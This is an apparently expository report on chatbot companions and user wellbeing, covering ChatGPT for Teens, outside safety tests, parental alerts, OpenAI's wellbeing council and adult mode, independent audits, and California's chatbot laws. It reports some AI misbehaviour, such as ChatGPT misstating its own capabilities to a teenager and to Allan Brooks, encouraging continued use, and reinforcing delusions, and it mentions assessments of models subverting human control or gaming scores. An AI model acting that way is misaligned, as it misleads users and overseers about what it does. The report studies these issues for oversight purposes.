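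De Freitas would keep the features that make a companion dependable, such as constant availability, empathy and validation, and remove abrupt updates, guilt appeals and pretended distress. He suspects that pleading makes users feel responsible for the chatbot, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone in need as well as losing a source of comfort. The farewell experiments give this idea little support so far, because guilt did not explain why people stayed and "I need you" was the least effective of the five manipulative replies. However, participants had talked to the chatbot, Jessie, for only fifteen minutes. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on users who are already attached, but nobody has tested this yet.

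It is less clear that a chatbot should keep validating its users. OpenAI withdrew an update because it validated people too readily, and GPT-5 upset some users partly because it validated them less. If a company never changed a model its users loved, it would spare them grief but might leave them with a chatbot that confirmed their delusions. A company that treats attachment as a risk factor can still make a model less validating, but it should give users notice and time to adjust, and check how they are doing afterwards.

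It could also learn more from the next planned model retirement. A few weeks beforehand, it could ask consenting users how attached they were, how they were feeling and how often they saw other people, then let a random half keep the old model for three more months. If attached users who lost the model did worse than attached users who kept it, while other users fared the same either way, attachment would be a risk factor for harm from updates. If users who kept the model saw their friends less than those who lost it, keeping the companion would also have a downside.

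## ChatGPT for Teens: company usage figures against outside tests

Most of the trials and surveys described so far involved adults, but teenagers use the same chatbots. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. In the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promised stronger default protections and a chatbot that wouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

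ChatGPT for Teens is the ordinary chatbot with extra instructions, classifiers and interface features. Three of its protections bear most directly on wellbeing.

| Protection | What triggers it | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | A stated age under 18, or a model's estimate from chat topics, hours of use and account history | Teenagers who register as adults |
| Break reminders | Extended use | Heavy users whose use is split into short chats |
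| Alerts to parents | Signs of suicide risk, self-harm or violence and, since 10 September, disordered eating | Teenagers with no linked parent account |

If OpenAI mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult, the other teen protections don't apply. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that the company can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, and gives them some weaker protections in the meantime. Linking to a parent is optional, and the teenager can undo it. Linked parents can't read conversations, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says that alerts contain only what parents need to support their child's safety.

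### What the usage figures leave out

On 7 October OpenAI published its first report on teen use, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the main figures. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

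Only OpenAI could produce these figures. They are good evidence that most teenage users don't spend their evenings with ChatGPT, but much less informative about those who do. A hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers shows why.

| Group | Teenagers | Minutes a day each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 900 | 5 | 4,500 |
| Regular users | 85 | 75 | 6,375 |
| Heavy users, in one sitting | 15 | 240 | 3,600 |
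| Everyone | 1,000 | 14.5 on average | 14,475 |

Both of OpenAI's statements would be true of this group, even though a tenth of the teenagers account for more than two-thirds of the total time and the 15 heaviest users spend four hours a day with the chatbot.

Real use is also very uneven. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study of generative-AI apps on the devices of American children, some as young as four. Average use was 2.23 minutes on weekdays, but the median was 0.18 minutes a day, or about eleven seconds, and the heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes. In a Pew survey described in Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*, three in ten American teenagers used chatbots daily, and 16% did so several times a day or almost constantly. An average that includes occasional users is a poor measure of use among that 16%.

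The meaning of the 2% figure also depends on the period it covers. If nearly 2% of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for three hours on any given day, many more will do so at some point in a school term. If nearly 2% have done so at least once since August, long sessions are rare.

OpenAI can count only the teenagers it has identified. Teenagers who registered as adults to avoid the restrictions may use ChatGPT quite differently, and their hours count as adult use until they are identified through age prediction.

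Time spent is also a poor guide to harm, as Zhao and colleagues' trial with adults suggested. For example, a girl who spends six minutes each night asking how to hide an eating disorder would count as a light user, even though those conversations could harm her.

OpenAI also reported that users with access to the teen version sent more messages about education. If OpenAI compared their messages with those teenagers sent before the August launch, the start of the school year could explain the rise. Comparing them with messages from similar teenagers who did not yet have the new version would be more convincing, and the gradual rollout made this possible.

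### Whether the reminders made anyone stop

OpenAI's figure is consistent with reminders having either a small or a large effect, because a chat long enough to trigger one may be about to end anyway. Suppose that 48% of chats stop within five minutes of a reminder. If a long chat normally has a 10% chance of ending in any given minute, 41% would have stopped in that time without a reminder (1 − 0.9⁵), so the reminder would account for only 7 percentage points. If the usual chance is 2% a minute, only about 10% would have stopped, and the reminder would account for about 38 percentage points.

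The company could test whether the reminder leads teenagers to take breaks by randomly showing it after 60 or 70 minutes. It could then compare how many chats in each group end between minutes 60 and 65. Every teenager would still get a reminder. The company should also compare total use over the rest of the evening, because some teenagers may close one chat and open another instead of taking a break.

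The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. A teenager who starts a new chat for every question could therefore use ChatGPT all afternoon without getting a reminder, and wouldn't be counted in OpenAI's figure. Parents can set Quiet Hours, which lock the app, but the testers got around the lock by changing the device's time zone.

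### The outside tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute published its assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report. Its testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts they controlled, about half before the launch and half after. They rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the protections worked.

ChatGPT refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play, and generally did not help users attempt suicide, harm themselves or restrict their eating. The institute's clinicians judged much of its advice sound. It failed mainly at getting teenagers in crisis to someone who could help.

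The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, and says that funders have no control over what it publishes. Industry money could make a tester lenient towards its funders or harsh on their competitors. The best protection against either is tests that other people can repeat. The institute describes its personas and quotes many of its prompts, so anyone with a few accounts could try something similar, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check the 15-minute average.

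### The dispute over alerts

For the main test of parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before any conversation began. Testers then posed as one of four fictional teenagers in crisis. Amara, 14, wanted to end her life; Priya, 13, was cutting herself; Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

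Alerts did arrive on two other accounts, which testers had used for weeks.

| Accounts | Prompts sent | Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 13-year-old's, before launch | 990 | 541 | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| One 13-year-old's, after launch | 450 | 251 | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
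| More than a dozen new ones | Timed conversations | All conversations contained explicit disclosures | None |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) uses the result from the second row as its headline. This shouldn't be read as a detection rate of under half a percent, because a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message. The account in that row triggered one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, both fairly quickly. The stronger complaints are that neither alert gave the time of the conversation and that OpenAI sent no more alerts as the disclosures continued.

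The results for the new accounts are more worrying. The institute concludes that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than a new user.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. The company checks that an adult is the teenager's parent, which can take several hours, and aims to send alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. A spokesperson told Tech Times UK that the checks keep it from connecting a child to the wrong adult. That is a good reason for the delay, but families need to know about the delay. OpenAI told the institute about the wait of roughly three hours while reviewing a draft of the assessment, and has since added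 it to a help page.

The testers then checked their records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so the testers stood by their conclusion.

How convincing this is depends on the number of accounts in the second group, which the institute's note doesn't include. If an active alert system catches 80% of explicit crises, there is a one in five chance that it would send no alert for a single account that was active in time, but less than a one in 10,000 chance that it would send none for six. It also matters whether the three hours had passed before the conversation started or only by the time it ended. For the eating-disorder personas, the date matters too, because OpenAI didn't turn on those alerts until 10 September.

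The three-day wait before launch was far longer than any linking delay OpenAI has described, which suggests that linking time doesn't explain the missing alerts. But chat history may not explain them either. The two accounts that produced alerts were paid, while the new accounts were free, and testers sent the two groups different prompts.

It is also debatable whether an alert should have been sent in every case. Amara's father is abusive, and she tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. An alert could save her life or put her in more danger, so the lack of one is less clearly a failure in her case than in the others. Trained reviewers assess possible alerts, and a case like hers is a good reason to involve them.

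The testers found another problem that linking delays don't explain. ChatGPT told a teenager with a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though alerts were on. ChatGPT also misstated what the system around it can do when it falsely claimed to have filed a report for Allan Brooks. A teenager who believes such a statement may feel betrayed when her parents receive an alert, and stop confiding in anyone.

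### Missed referrals

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT directed teenagers to crisis resources. Before the tests, three psychiatrists decided which of 390 mental health prompts warranted such a resource, and they selected 201. Testers sent the selected prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| Share of the 201 replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
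| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the fourth row. It had missed nearly as many before the launch. The difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance, because the same prompt can get a different reply each time. A reply that sent a girl straight to her mother, without mentioning a hotline or a doctor, also counts as a miss.

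The fall in hotline referrals was larger and varied widely by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the clinicians judged that none of them needed one.

The institute cautions that it can't separate the effect of the teen version from that of any change to the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI released a new everyday model in August, and it scored worse than its predecessor on the company's own self-harm tests. The institute also didn't measure how often its testers would have given the same reply the same score.

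Fried reports that OpenAI objected, saying its larger-scale data show that under-18s received more hotline information over the period. Both findings could be correct. For example, if ChatGPT gave a hotline in 800 of 1,000 crisis conversations in July and 900 of 1,200 in September, the number would have risen while the share fell from 80% to 75%. Real teenagers may also ask about drugs more often, relative to depression, than the institute's testers did. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the share of crisis conversations on each topic that included a hotline.

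### Friendliness and follow-up questions

After the launch, ChatGPT also asked questions in only 13% of its replies to the serious prompts, down from nearly all before it. The earlier questions were often safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. OpenAI may have been trying to remove the closing questions that keep people talking, which critics had long complained about. If so, it also removed questions that a doctor would ask. Some replies still encouraged users to continue, but through offers, such as inviting a teenager with symptoms of psychosis to keep talking about what he was noticing.

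ChatGPT also interrupted crisis conversations with requests for feedback. After a tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, it showed a prompt to choose between two replies. The prompt was badly timed, and it could also add the preferences of someone who seems to be losing touch with reality to the approval data that OpenAI uses to improve its models.

Outside a crisis, ChatGPT still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same reply it gave before the launch. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely when the risk was attachment to ChatGPT. These tests are good evidence that OpenAI hasn't fully carried out its own rules. They don't show that the friendliness harms teenagers, and Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer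 chatbots included only adults.

The test of age prediction is less conclusive. Testers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged that one user was 13, but OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teen version. The company says a prediction can take two weeks, so the testers may have stopped too early. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old who has stated her age to go without the full protections.

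### A test that would settle the dispute over alerts

OpenAI and the institute make different predictions about accounts that neither has tested systematically in public.

| Account on which a teenager discloses a crisis | If only the linking delay matters | If sensitive chat history is required |
|---|---|---|
| Linked for one hour, no history | No alert | No alert |
| Linked for two days, no history | Alert | No alert |
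| Linked for two days, weeks of homework questions | Alert | No alert |
| Linked for two days, weeks of sensitive conversations | Alert | Alert |

Results from the middle two rows would settle the question. A tester could create 80 accounts of the same type, randomly assign 20 to each row, and use the same scripts throughout. If none of the 20 accounts in the second row produced an alert, the true alert rate for such accounts would almost certainly be below 15%. Another 20 accounts with dark but harmless conversations, such as requests for help with a murder story, would test for false alarms.

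The institute could run this test without OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI could make the result more useful by confirming when each link became active and reporting what happened to each conversation. OpenAI needs a better classifier if the current one missed the disclosure, but the script may be the problem if a reviewer dismissed it, perhaps because it looked like a test.

Missed crises would still be hard to count without reading private chats, but false alarms are easier to measure. OpenAI could ask each parent, a week after an alert, whether there had been cause for concern. It could then publish the answers, along with the number of alerts it sent and how long they took to arrive.

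## OpenAI's expert council and proposals for independent review

The dispute over parental alerts is hard to settle partly because outsiders can't compare the institute's test accounts with OpenAI's records. OpenAI has a standing group of outside wellbeing experts, several of whom study young people, but it set the group up to give advice.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on 14 October, describes the council's work and its eight original members. David Bickham and Mathilde Cerioli study how technology affects children, Munmun De Choudhury and David Mohr study its uses in mental health, and Tracy Dennis-Tiwary designs digital games for mental health. Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation, Sara Johansen is a Stanford psychiatrist, and Andrew Przybylski is an Oxford psychologist. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council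 for ChatGPT* (2025) repeats Ars Technica's criticism that none of the eight specialised in suicide prevention, even though a lawsuit had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six members, without Johansen or Przybylski. Johansen now works for the company as head of mental health and wellbeing product policy, according to OpenAI's announcement of a partnership with the American Psychological Association. She may have more influence there than she had as an adviser. But members who might later want a job at OpenAI have a reason to criticize it less, and the announcement includes no waiting period between the two roles.

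OpenAI asked the council to advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Members have regular check-ins and meetings, and began with an in-person session on the company's current work. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't promise them access to conversations, usage figures or test results, or the right to publish disagreements. Their advice isn't binding, since OpenAI writes that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

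The council has influenced some products. OpenAI consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the council with helping on Trusted Contact. In those cases OpenAI wanted to build the feature and needed help doing it well. The council had much less influence when it opposed a feature altogether.

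### The dispute over adult mode

By 16 October 2025, two days after OpenAI announced the council, Altman was publicly defending a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into what followed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) covers the decision to shelve the plan, which the Financial Times first reported.

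| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces the feature, due in December |
| January 2026 | OpenAI briefs the council, which objects unanimously |
| Start of March | OpenAI delays the launch again, citing work that matters to more users |
| 16 March | The Journal reports the council's objection |
| 26 March | OpenAI confirms that the plan is on hold indefinitely |

The council warned that minors would find ways to access AI-generated erotica and that it could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that the company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

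The warning about minors was supported by OpenAI's error rate: at one point its age prediction system misclassified under-18s as adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though only some would look for erotica. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

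The warning about dependence had less direct support. Moore and colleagues found a link between romantic messages and longer conversations, but among people who already reported harm. Kirk and colleagues' trial tested warmth rather than erotica.

Altman's defence was that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He also wrote that the company isn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). This is a serious reply to the worry about dependence, because psychologists can estimate how likely a product is to harm adults, but whether adults should be free to take that risk isn't a clinical question. It doesn't answer the worry about minors, since the freedom of adults doesn't justify giving erotica to a 14-year-old whom the software has mistaken for an adult.

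OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research into explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. That matches the council's concern about dependence, but OpenAI had known about this concern since January and kept working on the feature. By late March the objection was public and staff had questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission. Some investors had also asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests their doubts may have been decisive. Engineers were also struggling because models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story, adds that OpenAI was dropping side projects to concentrate on its main business.

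Because there were so many reasons at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the council's advice mattered. The advice may have had more effect after it appeared in a newspaper than it had in private, and the council had no announced right to make it public.

OpenAI was probably right to delay adult mode, even if it would have been harmless for most people. Replika badly hurt its users when it removed erotic role-play in 2023, so launching such a feature and later withdrawing it can do more damage than never launching it. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September.

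OpenAI could use the delay to run the research it described. It could recruit adults who want the feature, check their identity documents, and give a randomly chosen half access three months before the rest. Before the trial, the council could choose the wellbeing measures, and OpenAI could publish what result would rule out a launch. The council's expertise would then limit what the company could do later.

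### Five ways to organise review

Other kinds of reviewer might have handled adult mode differently, and each has at least one real proposal or example behind it.

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to letting testers' concerns block a launch, which is close to an internal veto. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, proposes for regular outside audits a public set of tests that researchers in human-computer interaction build and domain experts check. Transluce has published a template of the researcher access agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its August 2026 mental health tests. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, which is a form of incident reporting.

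| Design | Who sets the measures | Who sees raw data | Who can publish | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wellbeing team with a veto | The team, within company policy | The team | The company | The team, unless executives overrule it |
| OpenAI's advisory council | OpenAI, with the council's advice | OpenAI; no access announced for members | OpenAI; no right announced for members | OpenAI |
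| Audits on the ImpactBench model | Outside researchers and experts | Everyone, but the conversations are simulated | The researchers | Nobody |
| Researcher access on Transluce's model | Transluce, with clinicians | The companies; Transluce gets anonymised data | Transluce | Nobody |
| Incident reports from clinicians | Whoever defines an incident | The clinician, and researchers if the patient consents | The body that collects the reports | A regulator, if the law allows |

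Of these reviewers, only an internal team could have stopped adult mode in January without outside help, but its members work for the people they may need to oppose. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns. Even if that is right, colleagues who knew only the timing might have become more cautious.

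A veto that depends on one respected person may also disappear when that person leaves. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* lists Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, among many departures. OpenAI could make the veto more durable by writing down who may overrule the team and sending each decision to do so to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that can delay a release.

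In one public audit, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures. Models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They were relatively good at emotional support and worst at helping people learn for themselves.

A language model did the scoring, and the majority view of human experts matched it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The team also gives a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

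kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa of 0.667 implies that chance would have produced agreement in about half of the cases. The automated judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance, which is good enough to compare models but not to judge a single conversation.

The rankings also changed with the weight given to each area. Suppose one model scores 90 on emotional support and 50 on learning, while another scores 75 and 70. With equal weights, the second model wins by 72.5 to 70. If emotional support has 70% of the weight, the first wins by 78 to 73.5. Whoever sets the weights can decide the winner without changing any measurements, so an operator shouldn't choose them alone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues let readers trace each total back to the underlying measures and transcripts.

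Outsiders can usually run such tests only on models they can already use. They could have found faults in adult mode after its launch, but the council heard about the feature months earlier.

Transluce's work is a good example of what access to company data adds. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real mental health conversations, which Transluce used to make its 157 simulated users more realistic. More than 30 clinical experts helped it define 14 behaviours to look for. Seven have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models.

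The companies also let Transluce compare their consumer apps with the developer versions that most outside testers use. Apart from banners offering crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This suggests that tests of the developer versions, which researchers can run without special access, are a fair guide to what the public gets. Transluce released its transcripts, its scores and a privacy-protecting dataset on real use, so others can check much of the work. Transluce still couldn't make a company fix anything, and the companies could have declined to take part.

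Incident reporting can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on adult mode, *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), is a machine-written summary about a product that never launched. A monitor can easily pick up a story covered by newspapers around the world, but it would have missed Allan Brooks's emails to OpenAI's support team. Reports from clinicians, or from operators themselves, would therefore add a lot.

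Incident reports are better for discovering what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does, because the number of reports depends on the reporting rate as well as the amount of harm. If 400 people are harmed each year and clinicians report 5% of cases, there will be 20 reports. If a publicity campaign raises the reporting rate to 15%, there will be 60, with no change in harm.

### Whether OpenAI's embedded assessors cover wellbeing

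In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company. Their assessments cover alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of the assignments announced so far covers user wellbeing.

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it |
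| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and the systems that monitor for it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a score |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training |

Manipulation comes closest to user wellbeing. A chatbot that makes Ruth feel guilty for going to bed is manipulating her, and Transluce might examine a test for that. But its assignment would be to judge the test, not Ruth's sleep or friendships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the first assessments concentrate on models "during training and internal use", before the public talks to them.

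The terms could still serve as a model for a wellbeing audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will spend six weeks on site, without payment from OpenAI, reading internal tests and large numbers of transcripts from training and evaluation. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but the Safety and Security Committee receives the full report, and Transluce can take disagreements directly to that committee. OpenAI has not announced any of these rights for its wellbeing council.

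Critics consider even these terms too weak. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

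Slack messages would be important evidence in a wellbeing audit. The Model Behavior team, which was overruled on HH, discussed it in a Slack channel. An auditor who saw HH's test results but not that channel would probably have approved the launch.

### Studying the conversations of users who have died

Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter confided in ChatGPT before taking her own life, has proposed that researchers study the conversations of users who have died. The public now learns about such conversations mostly from the users' families and their lawyers. The Next Web counts at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a death. These cases can show how a conversation went wrong, but not how often chatbots fail or help people at risk, because families are more likely to sue when the transcript looks bad for the company.

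A systematic study would need a comparison group, because the chatbot might treat suicidal users who survive the same way as those who die. Suppose researchers obtain the last month of conversations from 100 users who died by suicide and find that the chatbot discouraged 30 of them from telling anyone. If it also discouraged 10 of 100 similar users who survived, the odds of having been discouraged would be 30/70 among those who died and 10/90 among those who lived, a ratio of about 3.9. If it discouraged 30 of the survivors, the ratio would be 1, and the study would have found no link.

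Even a ratio of 3.9 wouldn't prove that the replies contributed to the deaths, because people closer to suicide may write things that draw worse replies. Matching people on what they had told the chatbot at the start of the month would help. Cases should also be found through coroners instead of lawsuits, and should include people whose families had never thought about a chatbot.

Britain has run a confidential inquiry along these lines since the 1990s, covering people who die by suicide after contact with mental health services. Clinicians supply details of each case, and the researchers publish patterns without naming patients. An inquiry into chatbots would similarly depend on the operator for case details, since relatives may not be able to open the user's account.

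Consent is the hardest part of studying the conversations of users who have died. A user may have told ChatGPT things she couldn't bear her parents to know, so their permission can't fully replace her own. Operators could ask users in advance, as Trusted Contact does for emergencies, whether researchers may read their conversations if they die. For people who were never asked, an ethics committee could allow researchers to study the transcript without showing it to the family.

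### Operators' objections

Privacy is the strongest objection to giving outsiders raw data, because a conversation can identify someone even after a company removes the name. But most reviews don't need raw conversations from the whole user base. Transluce worked with anonymised information and simulated users, and people can donate transcripts, as Brooks did. A reviewer who needs to check a classifier could read a small sample on the operator's premises and take away only the error rates. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold those rates, because they describe the classifier rather than any user.

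Operators also have trade secrets to protect. If outside reviewers published a training recipe, they would do real damage, because rivals could learn a lot from it. The agreements with the embedded assessors therefore allow redactions. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research says that OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can describe how redactions affect its conclusions. But Transluce's clause covers "other non-public information" as well as intellectual property, and almost all wellbeing figures are non-public. A wellbeing agreement would need to list in advance the figures that an operator can't remove, such as the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT replied badly.

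The speed of review is also a fair concern. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's everyday model in both June and August 2026, so a full audit of every version would delay improvements as well as mistakes. Reviewers could run a short, fixed set of tests on each update and save longer reviews for new kinds of product. Companies should also remain free to withdraw a model without permission. If OpenAI had needed permission to roll back HH, the rollback might have taken weeks instead of days. Adult mode was a new kind of product, and OpenAI had already spent months on it and repeatedly delayed it for its own reasons, so a proper review need not have delayed it further.

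Finally, operators can point out that the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 disagreed about a quarter of the time, which would make a single clinician's veto rather arbitrary. A panel helps if the disagreement comes from individual error. If each clinician has an 80% chance of reaching the view most of the profession would take, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three has about a 90% chance of reaching it (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

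A larger panel won't help if its members have different priorities, for example if some put an adult's freedom first and others put her safety first. The panel can then publish how it split and why, and leave the choice to the company. But all eight advisers objected to adult mode. OpenAI could have kept the final decision and still promised to publish any unanimous objection, with its reply, before a launch. Users would then have learned the council's view without a leak to a newspaper.

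## California's reporting law and other legal duties

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies that run companion chatbots in California to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The state will publish these numbers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

### What SB 243 requires

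SB 243 applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it, so the law probably covers ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. But it exempts chatbots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video-game characters and voice assistants. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, mentions a concern that mainstream providers may use these exemptions to avoid the law. It would be hard for a company to claim that ChatGPT is used only for exempt purposes,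 because many people confide in it.

An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses such thoughts, the operator must show a notification that points them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

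Operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. They must state how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The first reports, due from 1 July 2027, should therefore cover 2026.

Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law doesn't define. Clinicians have well-tested interviews for this, such as the Columbia scale, which distinguishes a wish to be dead from an intention to act on a plan. But clinicians can ask follow-up questions, while an operator usually has only what the user typed. With no definition to follow, one company might check its classifier against clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and another might just cite the research that inspired its classifier.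 JCOTS points out that nobody can clarify vague terms in laws like this one without a technical agency to write detailed rules.

Oddly, the results of this measurement don't go into the report, which may contain only the items on the law's list. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits and counts of how often an operator detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law has none of these. Both counts would have been more useful than the count of referrals that the law kept, because the first would have given a figure to compare referrals against and the second would have recorded possible misconduct by the chatbot. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request.

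SB 243 lets anyone injured by an operator's violation sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum helps people whose distress is hard to value in dollars, but it does little to enforce the reporting duty, because a user would struggle to show that a misleading report had injured her. The law sets no fine for a bad report and assigns no agency to check reports, though operators remain subject to California's other laws.

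### Changes in 2026

In 2026, California kept its reporting duty unchanged but replaced SB 243's specific protections for minors with much stronger ones. Newsom signed the new law, SB 1119 (known as Adam's Law), on 10 September. Most of the new protections start on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The old protections, such as a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, may lapse in January, when new California laws usually take effect. That would leave a six-month gap in these protections.

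| Duty under Adam's Law | Main content |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot | Results of any tests for each kind of harm to children, and how the operator tested |
| Default limits that only a parent can change | One hour per session and two hours a day |
| Reasonable measures to control the chatbot's behaviour | No encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or flattering excessively |
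| Independent audits, the first by January 2029 and then every two years | Whether the operator has followed the law |
| Public complaints channel, by January 2028 | Reports from consumers to the Attorney General |

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can also sue.

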